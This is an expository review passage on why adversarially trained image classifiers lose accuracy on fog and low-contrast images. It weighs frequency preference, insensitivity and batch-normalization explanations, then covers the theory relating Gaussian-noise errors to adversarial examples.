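Li and colleagues tested which frequencies networks rely on by using hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. When the cutoff between them is very low, nearly everything comes from the second picture, and a network usually gives that picture's label. As the cutoff rises, the network switches to the first picture's label. The reversal frequency is the cutoff at which the two labels are equally likely, so it is lower for a network that relies more on low frequencies.

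One study compared six baseline CIFAR-10 networks with seven adversarially trained networks and two trained for corruption robustness. All the robust networks had lower reversal frequencies than the baselines. It also took larger adversarial perturbations to fool them, and more of the energy in those perturbations was at low frequencies. This extends Yin's result from one adversarially trained network to several.

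To see how much frequency preference alone could explain, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with a fixed Gaussian blur in front. Stronger blur lowered the reversal frequency. It also raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at first, then reduced it as the blur removed too much of the image. Most of the other networks, except those trained for corruption robustness, lay close to the curve for the blurred networks. The blur series is an intervention, but the comparison with adversarially trained networks is only a correlation, and it uses average accuracy, which hides the separate results for fog and contrast.

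The fit was worse on ImageNet, where the two adversarially trained networks relied on lower frequencies than the standard network but were less accurate on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues suggested that these two networks' clean accuracy was too low for a fair comparison, and that some robust features of larger photographs may not be low-frequency.

The same study found a similar preference in a ResNet-18 trained with an extra loss term, which pushed its internal representations of images towards those recorded in mouse visual cortex. This part of the mouse brain responds mainly to coarse patterns. On a scale where 1 is the highest frequency, the network's reversal frequency was 0.37, compared with 0.53 for the baseline. Among corrupted images, it improved most on those with noise. Matching monkey recordings, which contain finer detail, changed the frequency preference less.

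The preference for low frequencies also appears inside the networks. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were smoother than those of a standard one. Some researchers treat this preference as a defect to correct. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) argues that adversarially trained networks lose valuable high-frequency information. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) improved adversarial robustness by adding a module that adjusts the balance of low and high frequencies inside the network during adversarial training. Using the fewest high frequencies is therefore not necessarily the best way to resist attacks.

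### Transformers and self-supervised networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and vision transformers use frequencies differently even after standard training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers resist high-frequency attacks better than convolutional networks, and that adding convolutional parts to them can weaken this resistance. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that removing high frequencies from test images hurt transformers less than convolutional networks. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests, the low and middle frequencies in attacks caused most of the damage to standard transformers, as they did for adversarially trained convolutional networks.

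If Yin's explanation is right, adversarial training should change a transformer's frequency bias less, because the transformer already depends less on high frequencies. Adversarial training might then also have smaller effects on robustness to noise, fog and contrast. Testing adversarially trained transformers on each corruption separately would be a good way to check.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, changed the order in which a transformer sees different frequencies. They worked with DINOv2, a method that trains vision transformers on unlabelled images. For the first 75% of training, their version used images shrunk to half their width and height, which removes fine detail. It then switched to full-size images. In a second version, they also added Gaussian noise to a random square patch of each full-size image. The table gives accuracy in per cent on corrupted ImageNet-100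 images for a selection of the 19 corruptions:

| Corruption | DINOv2 | Small images first | Small images first, then noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 51.5 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Fog | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Motion blur | 43.6 | 45.9 | 45.4 |
| Defocus blur | 42.0 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Average of 19 | 46.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |

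Starting training with small images had roughly the opposite effect to adversarial training. It improved robustness to contrast and fog corruptions and reduced robustness to noise and two types of blur, though most of the differences were small. Zhang and colleagues concluded that starting with small images makes the network rely more on high frequencies, perhaps because fine detail comes last in training. They inferred this from the corruption scores, so the scores are not independent evidence that frequency reliance explains them.

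The noise patches also challenge the idea of a fixed trade-off. In a separate comparison without the small images, they raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7% and on fog and contrast by about two points each. In Yin's tests, adding Gaussian noise to whole training images had lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. Patches leave much of each image clean, so the network can keep using fine detail there while learning to handle noise.

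Zhang and colleagues measured a Fourier heat map for the network trained with both changes. The network made fewer errors than the DINOv2 baseline across much of the spectrum, improving most clearly at low to middle frequencies, but it made more errors at middle to high frequencies.

### Removing low frequencies

If relying on low frequencies makes a network vulnerable to fog, networks that rely on them for reasons other than adversarial training should have the same weakness. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found this reliance in networks trained on tasks where texture matters more than shape, including classifying fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope images of tissue. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch without adversarial examples, then removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images. Most of the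 accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequencies, probably because these contain simple cues such as background shading.

Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy on these tasks by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur made little difference. A CIFAR-10 network, which used a wider range of frequencies, lost little accuracy in the same fog.

Şirin and colleagues then removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images. Accuracy in fog rose by up to 40%. It also rose by up to 10% on clean images, so the networks had been neglecting more useful information at higher frequencies. Results on blur were mixed because the new networks used better features but also depended more on the detail that blur removes.

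These networks learned to rely on low frequencies from their data rather than from adversarial training, yet they had the same vulnerability to fog. Changing the available frequencies improved accuracy in fog, which is causal evidence for the last step in Yin's explanation, much like the high-pass filter on ImageNet.

The principle may also apply to models that take both images and text. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how sensitive two such models were to patterns at each spatial frequency, then added random noise in one frequency band at a time. Noise did the most harm at the frequencies the models were most sensitive to. The study did not change how the models were trained, so it supports the link between sensitivity and errors but does not show how training creates the sensitivity.

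## Where the frequency explanation falls short

Yin's explanation fits noise and blur well, but it fits the low-frequency corruptions less well. If adversarially trained networks do badly on fog because low-frequency changes disturb them, then training on low-frequency noise should help with fog, and brightening a picture should greatly reduce such networks' accuracy, but neither prediction has held up.

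### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues tested the fog prediction themselves. They made "fog noise", a random pattern with the same average spectrum as fog:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,U_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma_{ij}^2).$$

Each U is one of the striped patterns from the heat maps, and each σ matches the typical strength of fog at that frequency. Gaussian augmentation improves accuracy on noise, so augmentation with fog noise might be expected to improve accuracy on fog. Instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fog fell at every severity:

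| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 90.0 |
| Fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 | 75.5 |

The 75.5% average is not much better than the 71.9% for ordinary Gaussian augmentation in the same study, so giving the training noise the spectrum of fog made little difference to how the network handled fog.

Yin and colleagues suggested that the reason is an asymmetry between high and low frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, and filtering those out lowers accuracy much faster than filtering out high ones. A network can therefore learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shading.

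This could explain why training on fog noise didn't help, but not why performance fell by up to 28 points. It also fits poorly with the heat map, which shows that the network trained on fog noise was more robust to low-frequency stripes than the standard network. The training made the network more robust to low-frequency noise, but not to fog.

One possible reason is that a spectrum shows only how much energy a change has at each frequency, not how the change relates to the picture. Fog noise is unrelated to the picture, whereas fog and reduced contrast both remove part of it.

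### Brightness

Brightening is about as low-frequency as a corruption can be. The benchmark code, as adapted in YAMLE, raises the largest of each pixel's three colour values by a fixed amount (0.05 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10-C) and scales the other two to keep the hue. For a grey picture, this adds the same number to every pixel, so the change is entirely at zero frequency, apart from clipping in very bright areas.

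Yet brightening the images lowered the accuracy of Yin's adversarially trained network by only 0.2 points from its clean accuracy, compared with 1.3 points for the standard network and 2.4 points for the network with a low-pass filter. Adversarial training and a forced reliance on low frequencies therefore had opposite effects on robustness to brightening.

Other networks also show no special weakness to brightness. In the ℓ2 experiments by Kireev and colleagues, training at the best radius lowered accuracy about as much on clean images as on brightened ones. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021), the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 8.7 points and that of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 by 8.4 points.

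One could make zero frequency an exception to the frequency explanation, since fog contains broad patches as well as a uniform shift. But the explanation would then no longer apply to low-frequency changes in general.

Another distinction is that brightening leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels mostly intact, while fog and reduced contrast shrink them.

### What reduced contrast does to each frequency

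For a picture x with mean x̄ in each colour channel, keeping a share c of the contrast makes the change

$$x' - x = (c-1)(x-\bar{x}), \qquad |\mathcal{F}(x'-x)|^2 = (1-c)^2\,|\mathcal{F}(x-\bar{x})|^2.$$

Reducing contrast scales every frequency in the picture by the same factor, apart from the mean. At c = 0.15, the broadest shading and the finest texture both keep 15% of their amplitude. The change has mostly low-frequency energy only because the picture does. Yin and colleagues defined high- and low-frequency corruptions relative to natural images, and by that standard reduced contrast is neither.

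This makes it hard to see why a preference for low frequencies should matter. Consider a very simple classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of a score:

$$s(x) = w\cdot(x-\bar{x}) + b, \qquad s(x') = c\,w\cdot(x-\bar{x}) + b.$$

The weights w determine which frequencies the classifier uses. If b is zero, lowering the contrast shrinks the score but never changes its sign, whatever the weights are. The label can change only if b is large compared with the shrunken signal. In this example, the damage depends on how strong a signal the classifier needs, not on which frequencies it uses.

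Real networks are more complicated, and Yin's filter experiments are evidence for the frequency explanation. Low-pass filters alone lowered accuracy on low-contrast images, and a mild high-pass filter raised it on ImageNet. Frequency preference therefore affects trained networks' robustness to reduced contrast. Filtering may also change how strong a signal the network needs, but the experiments didn't measure that.

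### Fog as a blend of picture and cloud

Fog also fades the picture. With w = c/(m + c), the benchmark's formula for a cloud pattern p of strength c and a picture with brightest value m becomes

$$x_{\text{fog}} = (1-w)\,x + w\,m\,p.$$

This fades the picture into a cloud. For a picture with m = 1, the five CIFAR-10-C severities leave 83%, 67%, 57%, 50% and 40% of the original contrast. ImageNet-C fog is much stronger, leaving 40% at its mildest setting, the same as the most severe CIFAR-10-C setting, and 25% at its most severe. This difference probably contributes to the much larger fog losses on ImageNet.

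Some settings of the fog and contrast corruptions leave the same amount of contrast, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much of the damage from fog comes from fading alone. The accuracies below are the ones Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C:

| Contrast left | Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Contrast | 94.2 | 84.6 |
| 50% | Fog | 91.7 | 68.4 |
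| 40% | Contrast | 93.7 | 82.1 |
| 40% | Fog | 76.6 | 44.2 |

Reducing image contrast to 40% lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by about 5 percentage points from 87% on clean images. Fog that reduces contrast by the same amount lowers it by about 43 points. Most of the damage from fog therefore depends on the cloud pattern it adds, either alone or in combination with the reduced contrast. This supports the frequency explanation for fog, because the cloud pattern is a low-frequency disturbance.

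Experiments by Şirin and colleagues on texture tasks also suggest that the cloud pattern added by fog corruption lowers accuracy. They removed the lowest frequencies after adding the fog, which took away part of the cloud as well as changing which frequencies the network learned to use. This improved accuracy without restoring the contrast that fog removes.

Fog and reduced contrast may do harm in different ways, even though Yin and colleagues classed both as low-frequency. That would fit an odd result from *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, where the architectures that best resisted attacks also ranked high on fog but tended to rank low on contrast.

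### Insensitivity to faint content

A rival explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes, and that in a low-contrast picture everything of interest is a small change. If an attack adds a perturbation δ to a low-contrast picture, the result is

$$x'+\delta = \bar{x} + c\left(x-\bar{x}+\frac{\delta}{c}\right).$$

So a change of δ in the low-contrast picture corresponds to a change of δ/c in the original. At c = 0.15, a network that doesn't respond to changes of 8 brightness steps misses differences that were 53 steps in the original. Adversarial training produces this insensitivity directly only near the training pictures, most of which have normal contrast, but the network may well be just as insensitive to changes in faded ones.

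As an invented illustration, suppose one unit of a network responds to an edge only if the brightness difference across it exceeds a threshold t. An edge with a difference of 0.20 shrinks to 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 at the severest contrast setting:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{standard, } t=0.01: &\quad 0.03 > 0.01, \text{ so the unit detects the edge}\\
\text{adversarially trained, } t=0.07: &\quad 0.03 < 0.07, \text{ so the unit misses it}
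\end{aligned}$$

The higher threshold helps the unit ignore false edges created by an attack. An ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 8/255 can brighten one side of a flat area and darken the other by 0.031 each, creating a false edge of about 0.063. Brightening a picture leaves the difference across a real edge at 0.20, so both units still detect it. Both also detect it at 40% contrast, where the difference is 0.08. This resembles the measured results, in which brightness does little harm and most of the damage from reduced contrast comes at the highest severities.

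Insensitivity could also explain the fog noise result. Training on noise of any spectrum may make a network insensitive to weak patterns, and fog weakens the patterns in an image. The same insensitivity would explain why a gradient penalty lowers accuracy on low-contrast images.

The smallest perturbation radii are a problem for this idea, because Kireev and colleagues found losses on low-contrast images at an ℓ2 radius of just 0.01. Even if an attack concentrates the whole change in one three-by-three patch, each value moves by only about half a brightness step. A threshold just high enough to block that change would hide almost nothing, even at 15% contrast. Adversarial training must also affect the network in some less direct way, perhaps by changing which features it learns.

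*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that adversarially trained networks can be too insensitive. It studies "invariance-based" adversarial examples, which reverse the usual attack by making a small change that alters what the picture shows while the network keeps its old label.

Tramèr and colleagues altered images within the radius that leading adversarially trained networks were supposed to withstand. People gave the altered images new labels, but the networks kept the original ones. The attack also worked on networks mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label within that radius, because the correct label had changed. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks less accurate on invariance-based examples like these.

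This supports the idea that making a network more robust can also make it ignore meaningful content. But it is only indirect evidence about fog and contrast, which leave the correct label unchanged. Missing a small change that alters the correct label is also a different failure from missing a whole object because the picture is faint.

### Shifted feature statistics

A third possible cause is batch normalization, which rescales each internal signal z using a mean μ and standard deviation σ stored during training:

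$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If corrupted images produce signals with a different mean or spread, the stored values no longer match them, and later layers receive inputs on the wrong scale. To test for this, researchers recompute μ and σ from a batch of corrupted images. This requires no labels and doesn't change the network's weights.

Reduced contrast is a particularly clear case. In the first layer, an edge detector's weights for each colour add up to zero, so a picture's average colour has no effect on its output. Lowering the contrast turns its signal z into cz, and the mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor. With recomputed values,

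$$\frac{cz-c\mu}{c\sigma} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The correction is exact for edge detectors of every spatial frequency if all images in the batch have the same c. It should work less well on fog, because the clouds differ from image to image.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, first tried this on standard networks. Recomputing the values from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Mixing the stored values with ones from a batch of eight images gave 48.6%. The values shifted most in early and late layers, and Schneider and colleagues suggested that brightness and contrast changes are superficial shifts that the first layers can correct.

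Nandy and colleagues applied the same test to adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of their results. "Stored" means the values from training, and "new" means values recomputed from the test images:

| Corruption | Standard, stored | Standard, new | ℓ∞-trained, stored | ℓ∞-trained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 75.2 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 60.8 |
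| Gaussian noise | 31.5 | 42.0 | 24.0 | 55.5 |
| Impulse noise | 26.3 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 53.7 |
| Defocus blur | 39.1 | 36.3 | 23.9 | 45.2 |
| Glass blur | 27.2 | 37.4 | 33.7 | 49.8 |
| Fog | 44.1 | 58.3 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Brightness | 66.5 | 69.8 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 50.9 | 9.1 | 43.0 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Average of 15 | 39.0 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

Recomputing the statistics almost eliminates the adversarially trained network's special weakness to fog and reduced contrast. With stored values, it keeps 11% of its clean accuracy on fog, while the standard network keeps 59%. With recomputed values, they keep 74% and 78%. On reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network goes from well behind the standard network to slightly ahead (71% against 68%). A network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 improved by similar amounts, from 6.1% to 42.4% accuracy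 on fog and from 9.6% to 44.0% on contrast.

The recovery on contrast is difficult to explain by frequency preference. For edge detectors in the first layer, the correction strengthens every frequency equally, so it doesn't change which frequencies the network prefers. The recovery on fog fits a frequency explanation better, because clouds greatly increase the spread of low-frequency signals, and dividing by that larger spread weakens those signals.

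The new statistics also help explain why adversarial training improved robustness to noise on CIFAR-10 but not in most of the early ImageNet comparisons. With the stored statistics, the adversarially trained network is worse than the standard one on Gaussian noise, but with the new ones it is 13.5 points better. The network had learned features that work well in noise, but its internal signals were on the wrong scale.

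After the scale is corrected, a pattern similar to Yin's also appears on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network is more accurate than the standard one on all three noise types and all four blur types, but less accurate on fog, contrast and brightness. Shifted statistics seem to cause most of the collapse on fog and contrast, while frequency preference may explain which corruptions each network handles better after the correction.

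Robustness may not require a network to ignore faint content. If it did, improving accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images should make the network easier to attack. Nandy and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics instead raised the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under attack from 34.2% to 41.1% on 2,000 test images. The rise may be partly artificial, because the statistics change with every batch, which makes the network harder to attack. To allow for this, they ran the attack against ten versions of the network at once.

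The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less complete. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, recomputed the statistics from only 32 images and measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Stored | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Standard | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ℓ2-trained, radius 0.5 | 83.6 | 86.6 |
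| CIFAR-10-C | ℓ∞-trained, radius 8/255 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-C | Standard | 39.2 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-C | ℓ2-trained, radius 3 | 31.1 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet-C | ℓ∞-trained, radius 8/255 | 23.8 | 38.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the standard network gains most from the correction, and the ℓ∞-trained network loses its five-point lead. Much of the average benefit of adversarial training on small images may therefore come from keeping the internal signals steady under corruption. On ImageNet-C, however, the adversarially trained networks gain most from it.

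These averages don't show what happened on fog and contrast. Benz and colleagues reported single corruptions only for a small standard network, a ResNet-20. At severity 3, replacing its stored values with estimates from 32 images left accuracy at about 80.6% on low-contrast images but lowered it from 90.4% to 82.6% on brightened ones. The stored values had worked well for brightness, so the drop suggests that estimating new ones from 32 images itself reduces accuracy. That reduction could have hidden a benefit on contrast.

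Some training results also fit the idea of shifted statistics. AdvProp, which keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, almost removed the accuracy loss on fog on CIFAR-10. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) describes Adversarial Batch Normalization, which uses PGD to change the means and standard deviations of the network's internal signals instead of the pixels, then trains the network on the result. On ImageNet-C, this method reduced errors on noise, fog and contrast at the same time.

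Stored statistics can't be the whole cause of corruption errors, though. Group normalization computes its statistics from each image separately, so it stores none. Schneider and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 with group normalization had an mCE of 72.4, only a little better than the ordinary version's 76.7 and much worse than the 62.2 the ordinary version reached with recomputed statistics.

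Shifted statistics also do not explain why the mismatch does so much more damage to adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, since both kinds of network receive the same faded pictures. Insensitivity is one possible reason, because a network that needs strong signals would perform worse when those signals are too weak. In that case, the two explanations would describe parts of the same process.

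### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Since fog combines a cloud with fading, the obvious experiment is to apply each without the other. Raising the contrast would be a useful third test, because it changes the network's internal statistics but makes the content stronger. The pictures would need to start with a narrow enough brightness range to avoid clipping. The table shows how much more accuracy each explanation, taken alone, predicts that an adversarially trained network would lose than a standard one:

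| Test | Frequency preference | Insensitivity | Shifted statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud without fading | Large loss | Little loss | Loss that new statistics reduce |
| Fading without a cloud | Little loss | Large loss | Loss that new statistics reduce |
| Raised contrast | Little loss | Little loss | Loss that new statistics reduce |

If the large loss appears only when cloud and fading occur together, the cause is probably the cloud's strength relative to the picture. This would be a narrower form of the frequency explanation.

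Yin's fog noise network could provide another test. Its training made it more robust to low-frequency patterns, so if reduced contrast is harmful because it is a low-frequency change, the network should handle it at least as well as a standard one. If the harm comes from insensitivity to weak patterns, the network should do worse than a standard one, as it did on fog.

The easiest missing experiment would repeat Nandy's test on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with large batches and separate results for fog and contrast. It needs no new training. A recovery as large as the one on ImageNet would suggest that the losses on small images, which Yin's explanation was meant to account for, also come mostly from signals on the wrong scale.

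## What the theory of Gaussian noise does and does not imply

Whatever causes the losses on fog and contrast, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial examples are one property. Ford and colleagues supported that idea with mathematics as well as experiments. The mathematics is about Gaussian noise, and how much it proves depends on which version of the idea is meant. Their 2019 paper contains three, from weakest to strongest:

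- Errors in Gaussian noise imply nearby adversarial examples. They wrote that adversarial examples follow naturally from the errors networks make on certain corrupted images.
- Improving either kind of robustness improves the other. They expected methods that move errors farther from clean images to help with Gaussian noise, "and vice versa".
- Adversarial robustness brings corruption robustness in general. According to their abstract, it "should go hand in hand" with better performance on "more general and realistic image corruptions".

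Ford and colleagues qualified the strongest version of their claim. Later in the paper, they expected successful defences to improve only "some types of corruption robustness" and said the relationship was more complicated for corruptions other than noise. They also reported the losses on fog and contrast, and gave them as a reason to test defences on many corruptions. The abstract of the conference version ends with a recommendation about noise alone, that researchers report a defence's test error on noisy images.

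### Classifiers with a flat boundary

The link between noise and adversarial examples is exact for a linear classifier, which chooses between two labels by a weighted total of the brightness values. Its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is flat. Suppose a clean image lies at ℓ2 distance d from this boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can change the label. That movement is a single random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d:

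$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear classifier has a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. Typical noise of this strength moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54, so this nearest error, an adversarial example, is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images.

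The gap comes from the number of dimensions. For an image with n values, the length of the noise is about σ√n, while its movement towards the boundary has standard deviation σ for any n. With only three values, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already derived this √n factor in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), and proved that it holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers if their boundaries curve only slightly.

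Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the closest error that PGD could find. Most images lay near the linear prediction on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with its closest errors farther away than predicted.

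PGD can miss closer errors, and the distance found also depends on which wrong labels the attack allows. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest error with that label would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, while an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024.

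Networks trained on noise still make many errors in noise, so the formula still applies to them. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1, and about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the decision boundaries are roughly flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of about 0.31.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

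Another theorem applies to error sets of any shape. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance shrinks as μ grows, but it is only an upper bound, so a model that rarely makes errors in noise can still have errors nearby.

The bound matches the expression for a linear classifier because flat boundaries are the best case. Among all error sets with the same probability under Gaussian noise, a set made up of everything on one side of a flat boundary has the fewest noisy images close to it.

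Ford and colleagues explicitly measured this distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. The distance from the clean image can be much larger. For example, a classifier could be wrong on every point more than 5.71 from a certain clean CIFAR-10 image and right on every closer point. Noise with σ = 0.1 would then cause errors 1% of the time, and half of the noisy copies would be within about 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as for a linear classifier with the same error rate.

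If a classifier makes errors on images with Gaussian noise, there must be adversarial examples near noisy images. Extending this conclusion to clean images depends on the decision boundary being roughly flat, and the evidence for that is experimental.

Errors on ordinary photographs do not force adversarial examples to be common either. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched for a region of image space that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and has few others nearby. They found one that contains 5.2% of the test images, with only 6.3% in it or within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. A classifier whose only errors were in that region would be adversarially robust on almost 94% of images. Nobody knows whether training could produce such a classifier, but the result rules out the distribution of the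 images as the main reason for adversarial examples. With Gaussian noise, by contrast, even if the 1% of images a classifier gets wrong are placed to have as few others nearby as possible, half of all noisy images are still close to an error.

### Whether noise accuracy brings adversarial robustness

For a linear classifier in Gaussian noise, increasing the distance d to the decision boundary always lowers the error rate μ, and vice versa, but the two improve at different rates. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases d only from 0.23 to 0.37. A network could therefore remove 99% of its errors in noise and still have adversarial examples almost as close as before.

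For other classifiers, the isoperimetric inequality supports an inference in only one direction, from robustness around noisy copies to a low error rate in noise. If at least half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are 0.5 or more from the nearest error, the error rate in that noise can be at most about 3 in 10 million. But adversarial training works on the neighbourhoods of clean images, and a network can be robust there and still do badly in noise, as an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did.

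The opposite direction has no such guarantee. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that random changes are very unlikely to reveal a nearby flat boundary when an image has many dimensions. They also trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a gradient-based attack fooled them on about 90% of test images. For each of these vulnerable images, they then tried 2,000 random changes, up to some multiple of the length of the successful attack:

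| Maximum length of random change, relative to the attack | Vulnerable images with at least one error in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

Random noise fooled a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet even less often. The attack fooled it on 94% of images, but random changes up to ten times as large caused an error on only 2.5% of those images.

The 41% is much higher than the linear formula predicts. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, only about 3 in 100,000 vulnerable images would have had an error under noise ten times as long as the attack. Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack overestimated the distance to them. A tester who relied on noise only a few times longer than the attack would still have found almost no errors.

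Training on noise has modest effects on adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues measured a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large drop in accuracy.

Noise accuracy does guarantee adversarial robustness for a classifier that takes a vote. In randomized smoothing, a network labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if the winning label has probability p in Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the vote's outcome. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this radius is 0.23, the same number as in Ford's example. But here it is a minimum distance, and it applies only to the vote. When the network labels a single image, it may have an adversarial example much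 closer than 0.23.

The mathematics supports the claim that adversarial robustness and robustness to noise improve together when the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian with equal strength in every direction. For networks in general, noisy images can be far from the nearest error only if accuracy in noise is high, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that distance. Measuring accuracy in noise is therefore a useful check on a new defence, but a poor substitute for testing it with adversarial attacks.

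### The same noise in fewer dimensions

Fog disturbs an image more in some directions than in others, because most of its energy is at low spatial frequencies. These can make up a small share of an image's dimensions. For example, the narrow band that Yin and colleagues used for low-frequency noise covers only 27 of 3,072 dimensions, with nine coefficients in each of the three colour channels.

Now put noise with the same typical length, 5.54, into those 27 dimensions alone. The standard deviation in each one rises from 0.1 to

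$$\frac{5.54}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 1.07.$$

Consider a linear classifier that reads only these dimensions and whose nearest error is still 0.23 away. In the low-frequency noise, its error rate is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.23}{1.07}\right) \approx 41\%,$$

compared with 1% in ordinary Gaussian noise. A linear classifier that ignores these dimensions never makes an error in the low-frequency noise, since the noise cannot change its total. Yet the two classifiers have the same distance to the nearest error and the same 1% error rate in ordinary noise. Neither measurement could tell them apart.

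Most classifiers would be somewhere in between. If f is the share of the squared weights in the 27 dimensions, the noise moves the image towards the boundary with standard deviation 1.07√f. With the nearest error at 0.23 in every case, the formula gives:

| Share of squared weights in the 27 dimensions | Error, ordinary Gaussian noise | Error, low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | almost 0 |
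| 0.9% (spread evenly over all 3,072) | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 37.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 41.4% |

The distinction is easy to overlook because a classifier with weights spread evenly across frequencies does equally well in both kinds of noise, as its row in the table shows.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) published the general form of this relationship for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, and extended it to nearly flat boundaries. They expected most classifiers to behave like the one with evenly spread weights. To test this on a standard ImageNet network, they added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. The prediction was approximately right, but on pictures with many white pixels the network sometimes tolerated more noise than their predicted upper limit. They suggested this was because white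 pixels often belong to the background, so the direction of the boundary is not random with respect to them.

The low frequencies are an even less random choice. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that an attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker. The 27 low-frequency dimensions are also about 1% of the total, but they hold a large part of the energy in photographs, and training can make a classifier rely on them more. If a classifier used only those dimensions, restricting the attacker to them would not hinder the attack at all.

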